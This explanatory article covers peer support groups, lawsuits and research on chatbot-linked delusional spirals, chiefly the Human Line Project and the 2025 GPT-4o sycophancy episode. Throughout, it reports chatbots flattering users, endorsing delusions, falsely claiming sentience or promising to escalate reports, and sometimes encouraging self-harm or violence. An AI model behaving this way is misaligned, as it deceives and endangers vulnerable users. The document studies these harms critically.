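# Organized groups of people harmed by chatbots and their influence on AI policy

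## Who reports harm from chatbots, and how they began to organize

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Current ones run on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Hundreds of millions of people use them. Since 2024, some users have said publicly that a chatbot damaged their mental health, and some families have said that one contributed to a relative's death. These users and families have formed support groups and foundations, sued chatbot companies and asked lawmakers for new rules.

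Reported harm means psychological injury or death that a user or relative attributes to a chatbot, whether or not anyone has established the cause. Harmed users are people who report that their own chatbot use injured them. Most accounts are personal testimony, sometimes supported by chat logs.

### Assistants and companions

ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is a general assistant that people use to look things up, draft letters or write code. A companion chatbot is designed to act as a friend, partner or fictional character. Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, lets users talk to invented personalities, many modeled on characters from films, books and games.

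People don't always use chatbots for the purpose they were designed for. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) coded 185 accounts that the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected through its website. ChatGPT featured in 68% of them and Character.AI in 8%. Yet the most common reason for using a chatbot was companionship, at 20%, just ahead of creative or leisure use and emotional support. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not treated as a primary focus.

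### How a delusional spiral could build

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's false belief and the chatbot's agreement strengthen each other. The factor researchers mention most is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Some of it comes from training, in which developers score a model's answers and adjust the model toward the higher-scoring ones. When users' approval counts toward the score, agreeable answers tend to score higher. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, quoted in Gavin's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk*, also points to a commercial motive, since companies want people to keep chatting and people like validation.

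The psychiatrist Ragy Girgis, interviewed in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, treats belief as a matter of degree, from 1% to 100% conviction. On this view, a chatbot can contribute to a delusion just by making someone more confident in an idea they already have. Suppose a user is 20% convinced that they have made a discovery in physics. The chatbot praises the idea and adds detail, and the user becomes a bit surer and states the claim more strongly. Because a language model composes each reply from the conversation so far, its next reply builds on both the stronger claim and the earlier praise. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behavior, lists feedback loops among the mechanisms that clinical papers have proposed.

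Opening a new chat used to interrupt such a loop, because the model started with no memory of earlier chats. Memory across chats removes that interruption. Most chatbots now distil past conversations into a lasting profile of the user, according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). In its experiments, models tended to agree more when they had any context about the user. *PersistBench* (2026) isolated the effect of memory by giving five models the same 200 queries with and without stored memories. Removing the memories cut sycophancy substantially in all five, though about 30% of answers on average still failed. The queries were designed to test for sycophancy, so the size of the drop may differ in everyday use.

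*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look at real spirals. The researchers obtained logs from 19 users, many of them members of a support group, and had a language model label all 391,562 messages while they checked a sample. Markers of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and in about a fifth the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after expressions of romantic interest or friendship, although such talk could be either a cause or a result of heavy use. The team kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, so the study includes no ordinary long chats to compare with the 80% figure.

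### Why "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis

In mid-2025, news outlets began to use the term "AI psychosis" for delusions or mania that appear or worsen during chatbot use. The term is popular, but no diagnostic manual contains it. Psychiatrists recognize psychosis by delusions, hallucinations, disorganized speech or disorganized behavior. When harmed users describe any of these symptoms, they mostly describe delusions. Raters working with Morrin and colleagues found clear descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102 of the 185 reports. Moore and colleagues use "AI delusions" instead of "AI psychosis" because it refers to a symptom without implying an illness.

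Another problem is that the label "AI psychosis" covers several situations. John Torous, a psychiatrist interviewed in Harvard University's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), separates them by the chatbot's role. It can be the catalyst, when symptoms start in a person with no history of psychosis, or it can amplify an existing illness. It can also be the co-author of a story that leads the user toward risky acts, or the object of the delusion, as when someone developing schizophrenia decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers. In that last case, taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. Torous expected a wave of patients after reading the news coverage, but it never came. He considers the catalyst role possible but very rare, and worries that the loose label obscures the people for whom it is real.

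Girgis holds that once a person is 100% convinced of a delusion, it can be managed but not reversed. Some harmed users say they were completely convinced and then recovered within weeks. Perhaps their conviction never reached 100%, or perhaps his scale doesn't fit these episodes well, but the accounts they gave to support groups aren't enough to tell which.

### Four kinds of claimant

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, is probably the best-known adult to report that a chatbot harmed him. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT a question about pi. He told Michigan Public, in *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), that over the following weeks the chatbot persuaded him he had invented mathematics that could break encryption, and that he phoned government authorities in two countries to warn them. He stopped believing this after Google's chatbot,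 Gemini, told him it wasn't possible. Brooks says he had no history of mental illness and that he had suicidal thoughts afterward. Adler, who read his transcripts with his permission, reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that they run to more than a million words.

Bereaved parents were the first to attract wide attention. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14. She alleges that he had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI character and that the company released its product without adequate safeguards. Most of the early court cases involve teenagers, but only 13 of the support group's 185 reports concern someone under 18, and the median age is 35.

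Partners and other relatives report what happened to someone who is often still alive and may see nothing wrong. A man who goes by the name Dex says his marriage ended after his wife told him she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. His report is second-hand, meaning it comes from a relative, partner or friend rather than the affected person. Of the 185 accounts, 95 are first-hand and 90 are second-hand. Parents, siblings and children gave 40 of the second-hand accounts, and partners gave 27.

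The last kind of claimant may never have used a chatbot. Tiru Chabba died in an attack on the Florida State University campus in April 2025, and investigators found that the man accused had consulted ChatGPT beforehand. Chabba's widow sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT harmed someone other than its user through that user's actions, so her complaint doesn't depend on showing that the user was also a victim.

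### The April 2025 update

Much of the argument about sycophancy goes back to an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable", and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* described it as endorsing harmful and delusional statements.

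OpenAI later explained why it had released the update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It relied on the test results and user feedback, a decision it called "the wrong call".

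The campaign took this as an admission by the manufacturer that a design choice could make a chatbot validate doubts and urge impulsive actions. The update explains less about individual cases than people sometimes assume. Morrin and colleagues found that in most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. They point to the update and to the arrival of cross-chat memory in the same month, but add that the cluster may only reflect growing use. The faulty version was live for less than a week. OpenAI had withdrawn it before Brooks's spiral began in May, so any effect ChatGPT had on him came from the version the company considered more balanced. Memory remained in place, which makes it a more plausible cause of a lasting effect. OpenAI said at the time that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. The later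 *PersistBench* results make that reassurance less convincing.

### From separate complaints to organizations

Families and harmed users organized in different ways. Garcia went to court with the help of lawyers who had already been suing social media companies. Adults coming out of a spiral had no such support and struggled even to report the problem. When Brooks tried to alert OpenAI through ChatGPT, it told him it would "escalate this conversation internally", which Adler counts as one of several false promises.

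Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Canada, started looking for help after a relative who believed ChatGPT was sentient was hospitalized involuntarily for three weeks. He found very little, so he searched Reddit for similar stories and sent their writers a form. He told Michigan Public that he sent about 25 messages in the first week and got around 10 replies, six of which described a death or a hospitalization. A handful of people, including Brooks and Dex, began talking in a Reddit chat that grew into the Human Line Project. The group now offers peer support, which is help from people who have had the same experience rather than from professionals. In November 2025, Brooks and several bereaved families sued OpenAI in the same batch of cases.

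The main dates are these:

- **October 2024:** Garcia files the first suit over a death linked to Character.AI.
- **December 2024:** Two Texas families sue the company over alleged harm to their children.
- **April 2025:** OpenAI releases its over-agreeable GPT-4o update and withdraws it within days.
- **August 2025:** The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sue OpenAI. The Human Line Project begins gathering the reports that King's College London later studied.
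- **September 2025:** Raine's father testifies before a US Senate subcommittee.
- **October 2025:** California enacts a law on companion chatbots. Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for users under 18.
- **November 2025:** Two legal organizations file seven suits against OpenAI, including Brooks's.
- **January 2026:** Character.AI and Google agree to settle Garcia's case and several others.
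- **April 2026:** A Senate committee unanimously advances the GUARD Act, a bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors.
- **October 2026:** Character.AI files for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blames "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as reported in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.
- **December 2026:** OpenAI still faces suits from harmed users and families, with similar California cases before one judge in a coordination proceeding, JCCP 5431.

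Two of the organizations behind these events, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Common Sense Media, had worked for years on issues involving children and social media before they took up chatbots. The Human Line Project and the Raine family's foundation began in response to reported harm from chatbots.

| Type | Organization | Founder | Date | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support group | Human Line Project | Etienne Brisson, with Allan Brooks, Dex and others | 2025 | Peer support for harmed users and families; collecting reports |
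| Family foundation | Adam Raine Foundation | Matthew and Maria Raine | 2025 | Warning families about the risks of chatbots for teenagers |
| Litigation group | Social Media Victims Law Center | Matthew Bergman | 2021 | Suing technology companies for families and harmed users |
| Litigation group | Tech Justice Law Project | Meetali Jain | 2023 | Bringing chatbot suits, often with the Law Center; policy work |
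| Child-safety campaign | Common Sense Media | James Steyer | 2003 | Rating products for families; lobbying for limits on minors' use of companion chatbots |

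## How peer support groups for chatbot users work

Peer support, in which people help others who have been through the same thing, is much older than chatbots. Alcoholics Anonymous has relied on it since 1935, with newcomers talking to people who used to drink and who don't need a degree to help. Peer supporters don't diagnose or prescribe. Therapists have training and legal duties toward their clients, but may never have had their clients' problems. Peer support also differs from campaigning, which tries to influence outsiders such as companies, courts and lawmakers and can succeed without making the campaigners feel better.

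The Human Line Project combines peer support with campaigning. Its members help each other on the chat platform Discord, where moderators make clear that the group doesn't replace professional therapy. The project also collects reports of harm and works with lawyers, journalists and researchers. According to *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025), it aims to help force AI companies to change their products by showing the harm they cause.

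### From a questionnaire to a support group

In March 2025 Etienne Brisson's family received an email from a relative who said he had used ChatGPT to develop an AI that was sentient and capable of love. He called it AlisS and hoped to build a business on it. Within a week he had cut off everyone in the family except Brisson, whose help he wanted. Brisson's mother called the police, who thought he had not eaten or slept in days and took him to a psychiatric hospital. He kept writing to the chatbot from there. In screenshots that Patriquin saw, the chatbot wrote that it would never leave him and offered to spend the 21 days of his stay helping him write about AI sentience.

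Brisson was 25 and made his living from business coaching, flipping houses and managing crews of student painters. He wrote two questionnaires, one for affected users and one for their friends and relatives. He asked whether the user had lost a job or gone to hospital, whether they believed the AI was conscious, and how their behavior had changed. He eventually sent the questionnaires to more than 100 people who had posted about such experiences, mostly on Reddit.

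Accounts of the founding date differ. Patriquin puts it at the end of March 2025, and The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* also gives March. Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* says Brisson founded the organization "over the summer". The organization probably began in March and its support group in the summer. Brisson launched the project while his relative was still in hospital, and it was documenting cases from the start of April. The support group grew out of a chat among four people, including Allan Brooks, whose spiral only began in May.

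Members called their group the Spiral Support Group, after "spiral," their word for these episodes, and moved it from Reddit to Discord when the original chat became unwieldy. It had about two dozen active members in July 2025 and nearly 200 by late November. A later news agency report in Daily Sabah gave a figure of 300, and The Hustle, writing after April 2026, gave about 400. About 20 people join the group's calls in a given week. The rest may use only the text channels or may have stopped taking part.

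### Allan Brooks's path from user to employee

Eight hours into his conversation about pi, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he was crazy. It said he was asking questions that "stretch the edges of human understanding", The Hustle reports. When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it said this gave him a unique perspective. Over the next three or four weeks, he came to believe that he had found a message from aliens and that his mathematics had made the chatbot sentient. He stopped eating, his work suffered and he saw less of his sons. He began to doubt his beliefs when none of the authorities he had contacted replied, and only then asked Gemini about the claims.

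Brooks looked for help on social media and received one of Brisson's questionnaires through Reddit. He told Patriquin that Brisson was the first person he had talked to who "knew exactly what I was talking about". That summer he gave his story to *The New York Times* and became a moderator of the new group. The Human Line Project hired him as its first employee in September 2025, according to Patriquin, or in October, according to The Hustle. He oversees the moderators. The project also referred him to the lawyers who filed his lawsuit against OpenAI in November.

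All of this happened within about six months of the end of his spiral. Brooks, who is now in therapy, was looking after people in crisis while still dealing with what he calls the most traumatic thing in his life.

### What happens when someone joins

At first the group was easy to join. Several people who were still deep in a spiral posted long messages, many written by a chatbot, about their beliefs, or argued with members that their own discoveries were real. Others came to defend AI or mock the group. Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call before giving them access to the server.

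New members then write an introduction explaining why they are there, and can read everyone else's. According to Dupré, moderators have found that this quickly shows people how similar their stories are. A man who believes a chatbot has chosen him alone to save the world finds that other people's chatbots told them the same thing. Some newcomers just read for days, or sit through a meeting with their camera and microphone off.

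Users and families have separate channels and separate weekly video calls because they tend to need different things. People who have recently come out of a spiral, whom the group calls "spiralers", often want to go over their old beliefs in detail, including what the chatbot promised and what its special vocabulary meant. Someone whose wife has left or whose son is living on the street can find that very hard to listen to. Dex, the moderator whose marriage ended, told the US radio network NPR, in the report that Michigan Public republished, that the most difficult member is someone who has recently come out of a spiral and still speaks of the chatbot with reverence.

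The separation is only partial, since most channels are open to everyone and both sides can join a general weekly call. Families hear users describe how important and understood the chatbot made them feel. Dex found this illuminating but painful, because it made him wonder what he had failed to provide. Users hear what a spiral does to the people around them. James, a moderator from upstate New York who had once believed that ChatGPT was alive, said that hearing this showed him where he would have ended up if he hadn't stopped.

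When The Hustle reported on the group, it held four video meetings a week and had members online around the clock. This constant availability is meant to imitate the way people use a chatbot, so that a lonely member can turn to a person instead. But James told NPR he values the group because people disagree with him and don't always answer right away. Much of the conversation has nothing to do with AI. Members post photos of pets and meals, remind each other to go outside, and meet weekly to make art.

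Relapse is common enough that the moderators have a routine for it. Some members join half convinced, go back to the chatbot and return a few days later. When someone disappears, the moderators get in touch and make sure they know they can come back.

### Talking to someone who still believes

Supporters in the group use a technique called LEAP, which The Hustle expands as "learn, empathize, agree, partner". Xavier Amador, the clinical psychologist who devised it, calls the first step "listen", and the difference matters because the method depends on listening. He developed LEAP for relatives and clinicians of people with serious mental illness who don't believe they are ill and who tend to hold that belief more firmly when someone argues with them.

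For example, a woman whose brother thinks his chatbot is alive would begin by repeating back what he has told her, without correcting it, until he feels understood. She would never say that the chatbot is alive, but she would acknowledge the emotion behind his belief, perhaps excitement or fear. She would then look for facts they both accept, for instance that he has barely slept this week, and say openly that they disagree about the rest. Finally, they would work together on something he also wants, such as getting some sleep or keeping his job.

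The early steps of LEAP look a bit like what a sycophantic chatbot does, since it also listens and agrees. But the chatbot endorses the belief itself, while a person using LEAP agrees only with things that are true. It is hard to know how well volunteers stick to this in late-night text exchanges.

### Can members pull each other out?

Brooks told Dupré that the group is meant to support people dealing with the aftermath of a spiral and to help others break out while they are still in one. Moderators and members say they have kept several users from having a breakdown. The evidence for this is their own testimony, and there is no count of how often they tried and failed.

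The best-documented recoveries seem to have begun before the person joined the Discord support group. Brooks came out of his spiral with the help of Gemini, before the group existed. James had spent $900 on a computer setup to free ChatGPT from OpenAI when he read the *Times* article about Brooks and recognized himself in it. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, believed for months that he and ChatGPT were teaching all language models to feel empathy. Then he saw Brooks on CNN, noticed that ChatGPT had made very similar claims to both of them, and wrote to him. James and Nicholls both joined the group afterward. Their stories suggest that hearing from someone with the same experience can break a spiral, even through a newspaper or television. The group seems to have mattered more later, when the problems were shame, isolation and the temptation to go back.

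Brisson and Brooks say they have the most success with people who have already started to doubt. That makes the group's effect hard to measure. Someone who agrees to a video call with strangers about their chatbot use is probably having doubts, and some of these people would have recovered anyway. Brooks says he gets as many emails from users who insist they were never delusional as from people like Nicholls. Dex joined hoping to learn how to reach his wife, but has given up that hope.

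How hard a belief is to shift also depends on its content. A claim to have broken encryption can be tested, and Brooks found that his was false when he checked it. Moderators find spiritual and conspiratorial beliefs much harder to shift, because there is often nothing to check. Brooks says some people no longer even need ChatGPT, because they see their delusion in everything.

Data from the project's web form can't answer the question. Morrin and colleagues found recovery in only 8 of the 185 reports and ongoing symptoms in 30. But the questionnaire for relatives had no question about recovery, and the raters often disagreed about which accounts described it. People who fill in the form also don't necessarily join the group.

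Research on other patients offers some indirect evidence that peer support may help. For *How do people recover from persecutory delusions?*, Sher, Craythorne and colleagues interviewed 15 patients who had recovered from the belief that others meant to harm them. The patients described support and respect from other people, routine, calm surroundings and medication as the basis of their recovery. A peer group can offer the support and some of the routine, but it can't prescribe medication. The study included only people who had recovered, so it can't show whether those who stayed ill had less support.

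Some people keep using chatbots as they recover. Brisson's relative came home in mid-April 2025 and now accepts that his conversations with AlisS led to his psychosis, but he found the bond hard to break and still uses ChatGPT occasionally. For *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people from an online community for those who have had such spirals. One said, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them."

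### What untrained moderators risk

Dupré describes a retired woman who flew to her son after learning that he was using methamphetamine and had become consumed by ChatGPT. She spent nights at the top of his stairs while he screamed in the basement, and texted with suicide hotlines. Dex also texted with her, and she says he helped her a lot. But her son may have needed emergency care, and a volunteer reading text messages can't judge whether a man is withdrawing from a drug, manic or about to hurt himself. If a relative relied on such a volunteer instead of calling for help, the delay could be dangerous.

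An untrained moderator on a video call may not notice that someone is at high risk of suicide. People who have just left a spiral could revive each other's beliefs by going over them in detail. The moderators are also under strain themselves, since several were in a spiral, or lost a partner to one, shortly before they started helping others.

The group responds partly by limiting what it promises. Brisson says he isn't a therapist or psychiatrist, and the project refers people to counseling services. A handful of mental health professionals belong to the group. It uses screening and separate channels to deal with conflicts moderators have already run into. The project has said little publicly about training for its moderators or whether a clinician supervises them, which seems a real gap for a service people turn to at any hour.

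### Money, staff and similar groups

Brisson and Benjamin Dorey, a 22-year-old he had mentored, had put $65,000 of their savings into the project by November 2025, when it had about 15 employees and volunteers. They told Patriquin that they expected to spend another $350,000 over the following year. Brisson later told The Hustle that he could keep the project going for another year and a half with money from his earlier businesses, and would then need a new source of income. He reports no pay as chief executive. Relying on the founders' own money keeps the group free of corporate donors, but several hundred people therefore depend on the savings of two young men.

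Established charities have begun to refer people to the project. AMI-Quebec's *AI Psychosis*, for example, directs readers worried about themselves or a relative to the project's resources page. AMI-Quebec, which helps families cope with mental illness, also runs free support groups, though these aren't specific to chatbots.

The Human Line Project is the best-documented group of its kind, but it has limited reach outside North America. Of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analyzed, 127 came from North America, 26 from Europe and only a few from elsewhere. Language may be part of the reason, although the need isn't limited to English speakers, since Moore and colleagues had to exclude eight chat logs in other languages.

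The closest older model is the hearing voices group, where people who hear voices meet to talk about them. Such groups exist well beyond North America. *It Was Like a Little Family* (Sears, 2026) reports on a British study which found that online groups reduced isolation and helped members feel more hopeful and get along better with their voices. Hearing voices groups explore what the voices mean and don't require anyone to get rid of them, whereas the Human Line Project wants people to stop believing what the chatbot told them. Success in one kind of group therefore doesn't guarantee success in the other. The evidence for hearing voices groups is also limited. *How do hearing voices peer-support groups work?*, based on questionnaires from 113 participants across the US, describes their effectiveness as unknown.

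### How a support group supplies plaintiffs and data

Brisson had lawsuits in mind almost from the start. He told The Hustle that his first reaction was "this is the next mass tort", meaning a wave of many people's claims over the same product. In March 2025, the month he founded the project, he contacted Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, who was already representing Megan Garcia against Character.AI. Jain wanted to know who was legitimate and met him before agreeing to anything, and they took a while to work out how to collaborate. By November the project had referred Brooks and others to her.

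Press coverage also brings in new members. Moderators let journalists into the Discord group to meet members who want to talk. The resulting stories reach people like James and Nicholls, who join and sometimes tell their own stories too. The project has also described its cases to lawmakers in the US and Canada.

The group helps researchers obtain chat logs, which are private, and find people who have had delusions, who are hard to locate. With members' consent, the project had identifying details removed from their logs before Moore and colleagues saw them. It also gave its web reports, without identifiers, to the researchers for the King's College London study and took no fee. Brisson co-authored that paper but took no part in the coding or analysis.

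Several papers now draw on chat logs from the same small set of people. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used 390,447 messages from 19 people, found through the project and through media contacts. The earlier chat-log study by Moore's team had a sample of almost exactly the same size, so the two must overlap heavily. *DelusionEval* turned transcripts from 18 users into 677 test conversations for newer chatbots. A reader who counts these papers as separate confirmations would overestimate how many spirals anyone has studied closely.

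The project's raw counts also appear in academic papers. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites the project as having documented almost 300 cases. When the King's team screened 237 of the project's web reports, they discarded 52 because they were duplicates, empty or not detailed enough to use.

A peer support group has a conflict of interest when the organization running it also needs witnesses, plaintiffs and chat logs, even if everyone acts in good faith. A person may come for comfort just after losing a job and a marriage. Members can decline these requests, but it isn't easy to say no to people who helped them. Reading dozens of similar stories in other members' introductions helps a newcomer let go of a delusion, but also teaches them how such stories usually go. When they later describe their own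 spiral to a researcher or a court, they may unintentionally tell it the way the group does. Chat logs saved before they joined are the best protection against this.

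## What members' reports can and cannot prove

Allan Brooks says that ChatGPT behaved badly and that its behavior harmed him. When the Human Line Project presents his story beside hundreds of others, it also suggests that such harm is common. These claims need different evidence. His account shows that he reported a harm, and his chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote. Proving that ChatGPT caused the harm requires some idea of what would have happened to him without it. Proving that such harm is common requires a count among ordinary users, most of whom have never contacted a support group.

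News coverage often moves from reporting a link to claiming a cause. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covered a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that drew on existing research. The article describes a link between extensive chatbot use and severe outcomes, but in its headline, chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harm.

### What people reported

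The King's College London study, published in September 2026, gives the most detailed breakdown of reported harm. It uses accounts that people submitted through the Human Line Project's web form between August 7, 2025 and February 2, 2026. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account and marked every item, such as delusions or job loss, as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements, and the totals count only items marked present.

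Of the 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts that Morrin and colleagues examined, 39 described a hospital admission (involuntary in 16 cases), 61 a broken relationship and 31 a lost job. Four relatives described a death by suicide. Of the 102 accounts with clear delusions, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 47 a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102, the writer said the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Only three accounts in the whole set mention a chatbot challenging a belief.

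The form influenced what people wrote. Relatives ticked boxes on a list of harms that included psychosis, delusions and isolation, and answered a separate question about whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships. Isolation appears in 84% of second-hand accounts, compared with 31% of first-hand ones. Part of that gap may be real, since people in a spiral may not notice how withdrawn they have become. Omissions are also hard to interpret, because an account that doesn't mention a hospital stay doesn't prove there wasn't one.

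The raters also disagreed a lot about delusions, the study's main outcome. Before the third rater stepped in, the pairs gave the same answer for 70.8% of accounts, and some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters' kappa was 0.52, roughly halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). That value implies that they would have agreed about 39% of the time by chance. Morrin and colleagues call the agreement moderate and suggest that many accounts were too brief to show how firmly someone held a belief. Other raters could easily have arrived at 90 or 115 instead of 102.

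The team calls its findings "preliminary signal detection" and says they can't be used to estimate prevalence or show causality. Nobody checked diagnoses, and the researchers relied on an existing form that wasn't designed for research. They declare that Morrin and the senior author, Thomas Pollak, receive OpenAI funding for unrelated mental health research, and that Brisson, a co-author, runs the group. Outsiders can request the coded data but can't read the accounts, which stay private to protect the people in them.

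Death counts from different sources may overlap, so adding them together could count the same person two or three times. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* cites at least 14 deaths linked to serious spirals, a figure it credits to 2025 reporting by the journalist Kashmir Hill. The King's data include four suicides, and one of the 19 people in the chat-log study by Moore's team also died by suicide. A "linked" death is also still a reported harm, because a coroner or researcher may never have examined the connection.

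### How many had a history of mental illness?

The Human Line Project says that more than 60% of its members had no history of mental illness. The figure matters to the campaign because it suggests that chatbots can harm people who were well. In the King's study, first-hand accounts seem to refute the figure and second-hand accounts seem to support it. An earlier psychiatric diagnosis appears in 54.7% of first-hand accounts, which leaves at most 45% without one, but in only 8.9% of second-hand accounts, which would leave 91% without one.

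| | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 30 | 38 |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% (form did not ask) |
| Earlier psychotic disorder | 8.4% | 3.3% (form did not ask) |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Suspected first episode of a mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |

A footnote in the study explains most of this. The relatives' form didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, so the 8.9% counts only the eight relatives who mentioned one anyway. The true number among those 90 people could be anything from 8 to 90. The study's combined figure of 32.4% (60 of 185 people) is incomplete for the same reason. If the first-hand answers are complete, the share of all 185 with an earlier diagnosis is between 32% and 77%, and the share without one is between 23% and 68%.

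The group's 60% falls toward the top of that range. Counting every missing answer as "no history" would give 68%. An organization working from its own forms could easily get a figure above 60% that way, though the project may have counted differently.

The group's members include friends and relatives as well as users, so percentages of members and percentages of web reports may refer to different sets of people.

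Self-selection affects both figures, probably in different ways. Someone who has never been ill has more reason to blame the chatbot and to look for others with the same story, which would raise the share of members with no history. Someone with a diagnosis may be more used to writing about their mental health, which would raise the 54.7%, or may attribute the episode to their illness and never contact the project, which would lower it. The first-hand and second-hand accounts also describe different groups of people. Those whose relatives wrote in were older and more often delusional, and many would not have filled in a form about themselves.

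Whether "most had no history" is true depends on what counts as a history. The Pulitzer Center describes Jim, who became unwell while talking to Grok, xAI's chatbot. He had diagnoses of ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder and had briefly been addicted to heroin in his 20s, but he had never had psychosis or mania. Among the first-hand accounts, only 8 of 95 mention an earlier psychotic disorder. The claim is therefore roughly true of psychosis but probably false of mental illness in general, at least for people who reported on themselves.

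Even if the 60% figure were reliable, it would be weaker evidence than it seems. Everyone who develops a psychotic illness has no history of psychosis before their first episode. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so many first episodes will happen to chatbot users by coincidence.

### What chat logs add

The King's raters read only descriptions of the conversations. Relatives often hadn't seen the conversations either, which may be why they reported validation less often than users did (26% versus 38%), even though they described more delusions. Chat logs are much better evidence of how a chatbot behaved.

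Moore and colleagues collected their logs between September 2025 and January 2026. Journalists referred some participants after checking the real events described in the chats. The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to label the messages with 28 codes they had drawn up, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. Of the chats whose model the researchers could identify, 81% used GPT-4o.

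Their best-known result is that more than 80% of chatbot messages showed sycophancy. The six behaviors counted as sycophancy include summarizing what the user has just said, which therapists also do. Such summaries appeared in 36.3% of messages. More worrying, the chatbot credited the user or the user's ideas with grand significance in 37.5% of messages. The paper also gives a lower overall figure for sycophancy, "more than 70%", as an average across participants. The difference may be due to heavy users, who have more weight when messages are pooled; three people account for 57% of all messages.

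Gemini's automatic labeling probably also makes the numbers too high. The researchers tested it on 560 messages, half chosen at random and half chosen because Gemini had flagged them. Gemini flagged 299 messages in total, and a majority of human raters agreed with 183 of those flags, or 61%. It missed only eight. In the random half, the raters confirmed 19 of its 49 flags. Moore and colleagues recommend the tool only for broad statistics or as a first filter before human review.

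The researchers checked the most serious messages by hand. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. Another 82 messages expressed violent thoughts about other people. The paper's introduction and chart put the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged these thoughts at a third, but the results section puts it at 17%. The higher figure is probably right. The chart gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence, so someone may have copied the wrong number into the results section. Either way, the percentages are based on a few dozen messages, and one person may have written many of them.

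A log can show that a chatbot behaved badly but not that a different chatbot would have done better. *DelusionEval* (August 2026) tests whether newer models do better by replaying parts of the same conversations to them. A model receives the real exchange up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which a second model scores for harmful behavior. The test then returns to the original transcript for the next message, so a good reply cannot change the course of the conversation.

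In the original transcripts, 86% of the replies tested for delusional behavior showed it, such as by endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient. For GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, the rate was 16%. This difference overstates the improvement because the researchers had chosen stretches of conversation where the original replies were bad, so almost any second attempt would look better. When they ran GPT-4o itself again, its rate fell to 50%. The drop from 50% to 16% is a fairer comparison. It is still a large improvement, and it bears on the legal argument that a safer design was possible.

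Progress was uneven. GPT-4o had been worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and xAI's Grok 4.20 improved least on the original transcripts. Models still did worse in long conversations. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%. The test leaves out the memory features of real chatbots, so it may make them look safer than they are. OpenAI and Google helped to fund both this work and the chat-log study, though the results don't seem especially favorable to either company.

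### Did the chatbot cause it?

Users who have come out of a spiral usually describe it as developing in stages. Yang and colleagues found that their interviewees often began with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or work on sweeping theories. Strong validation from the chatbot sometimes led them to treat it as an intellectual authority. Several came to believe it was alive. Some published their work or pursued patents, and some lost sleep or money. The team began the interviews, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes, in November 2025 and had spoken to 15 people by April 2026. Its published findings cover the first nine.

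The interviewees' accounts are consistent with the chat logs, but many interviewees also took part in the chat-log study. The interviewees were also explaining episodes they already regarded as mistakes. The researchers list both individual vulnerabilities and the chatbot's behavior as possible causes of these episodes.

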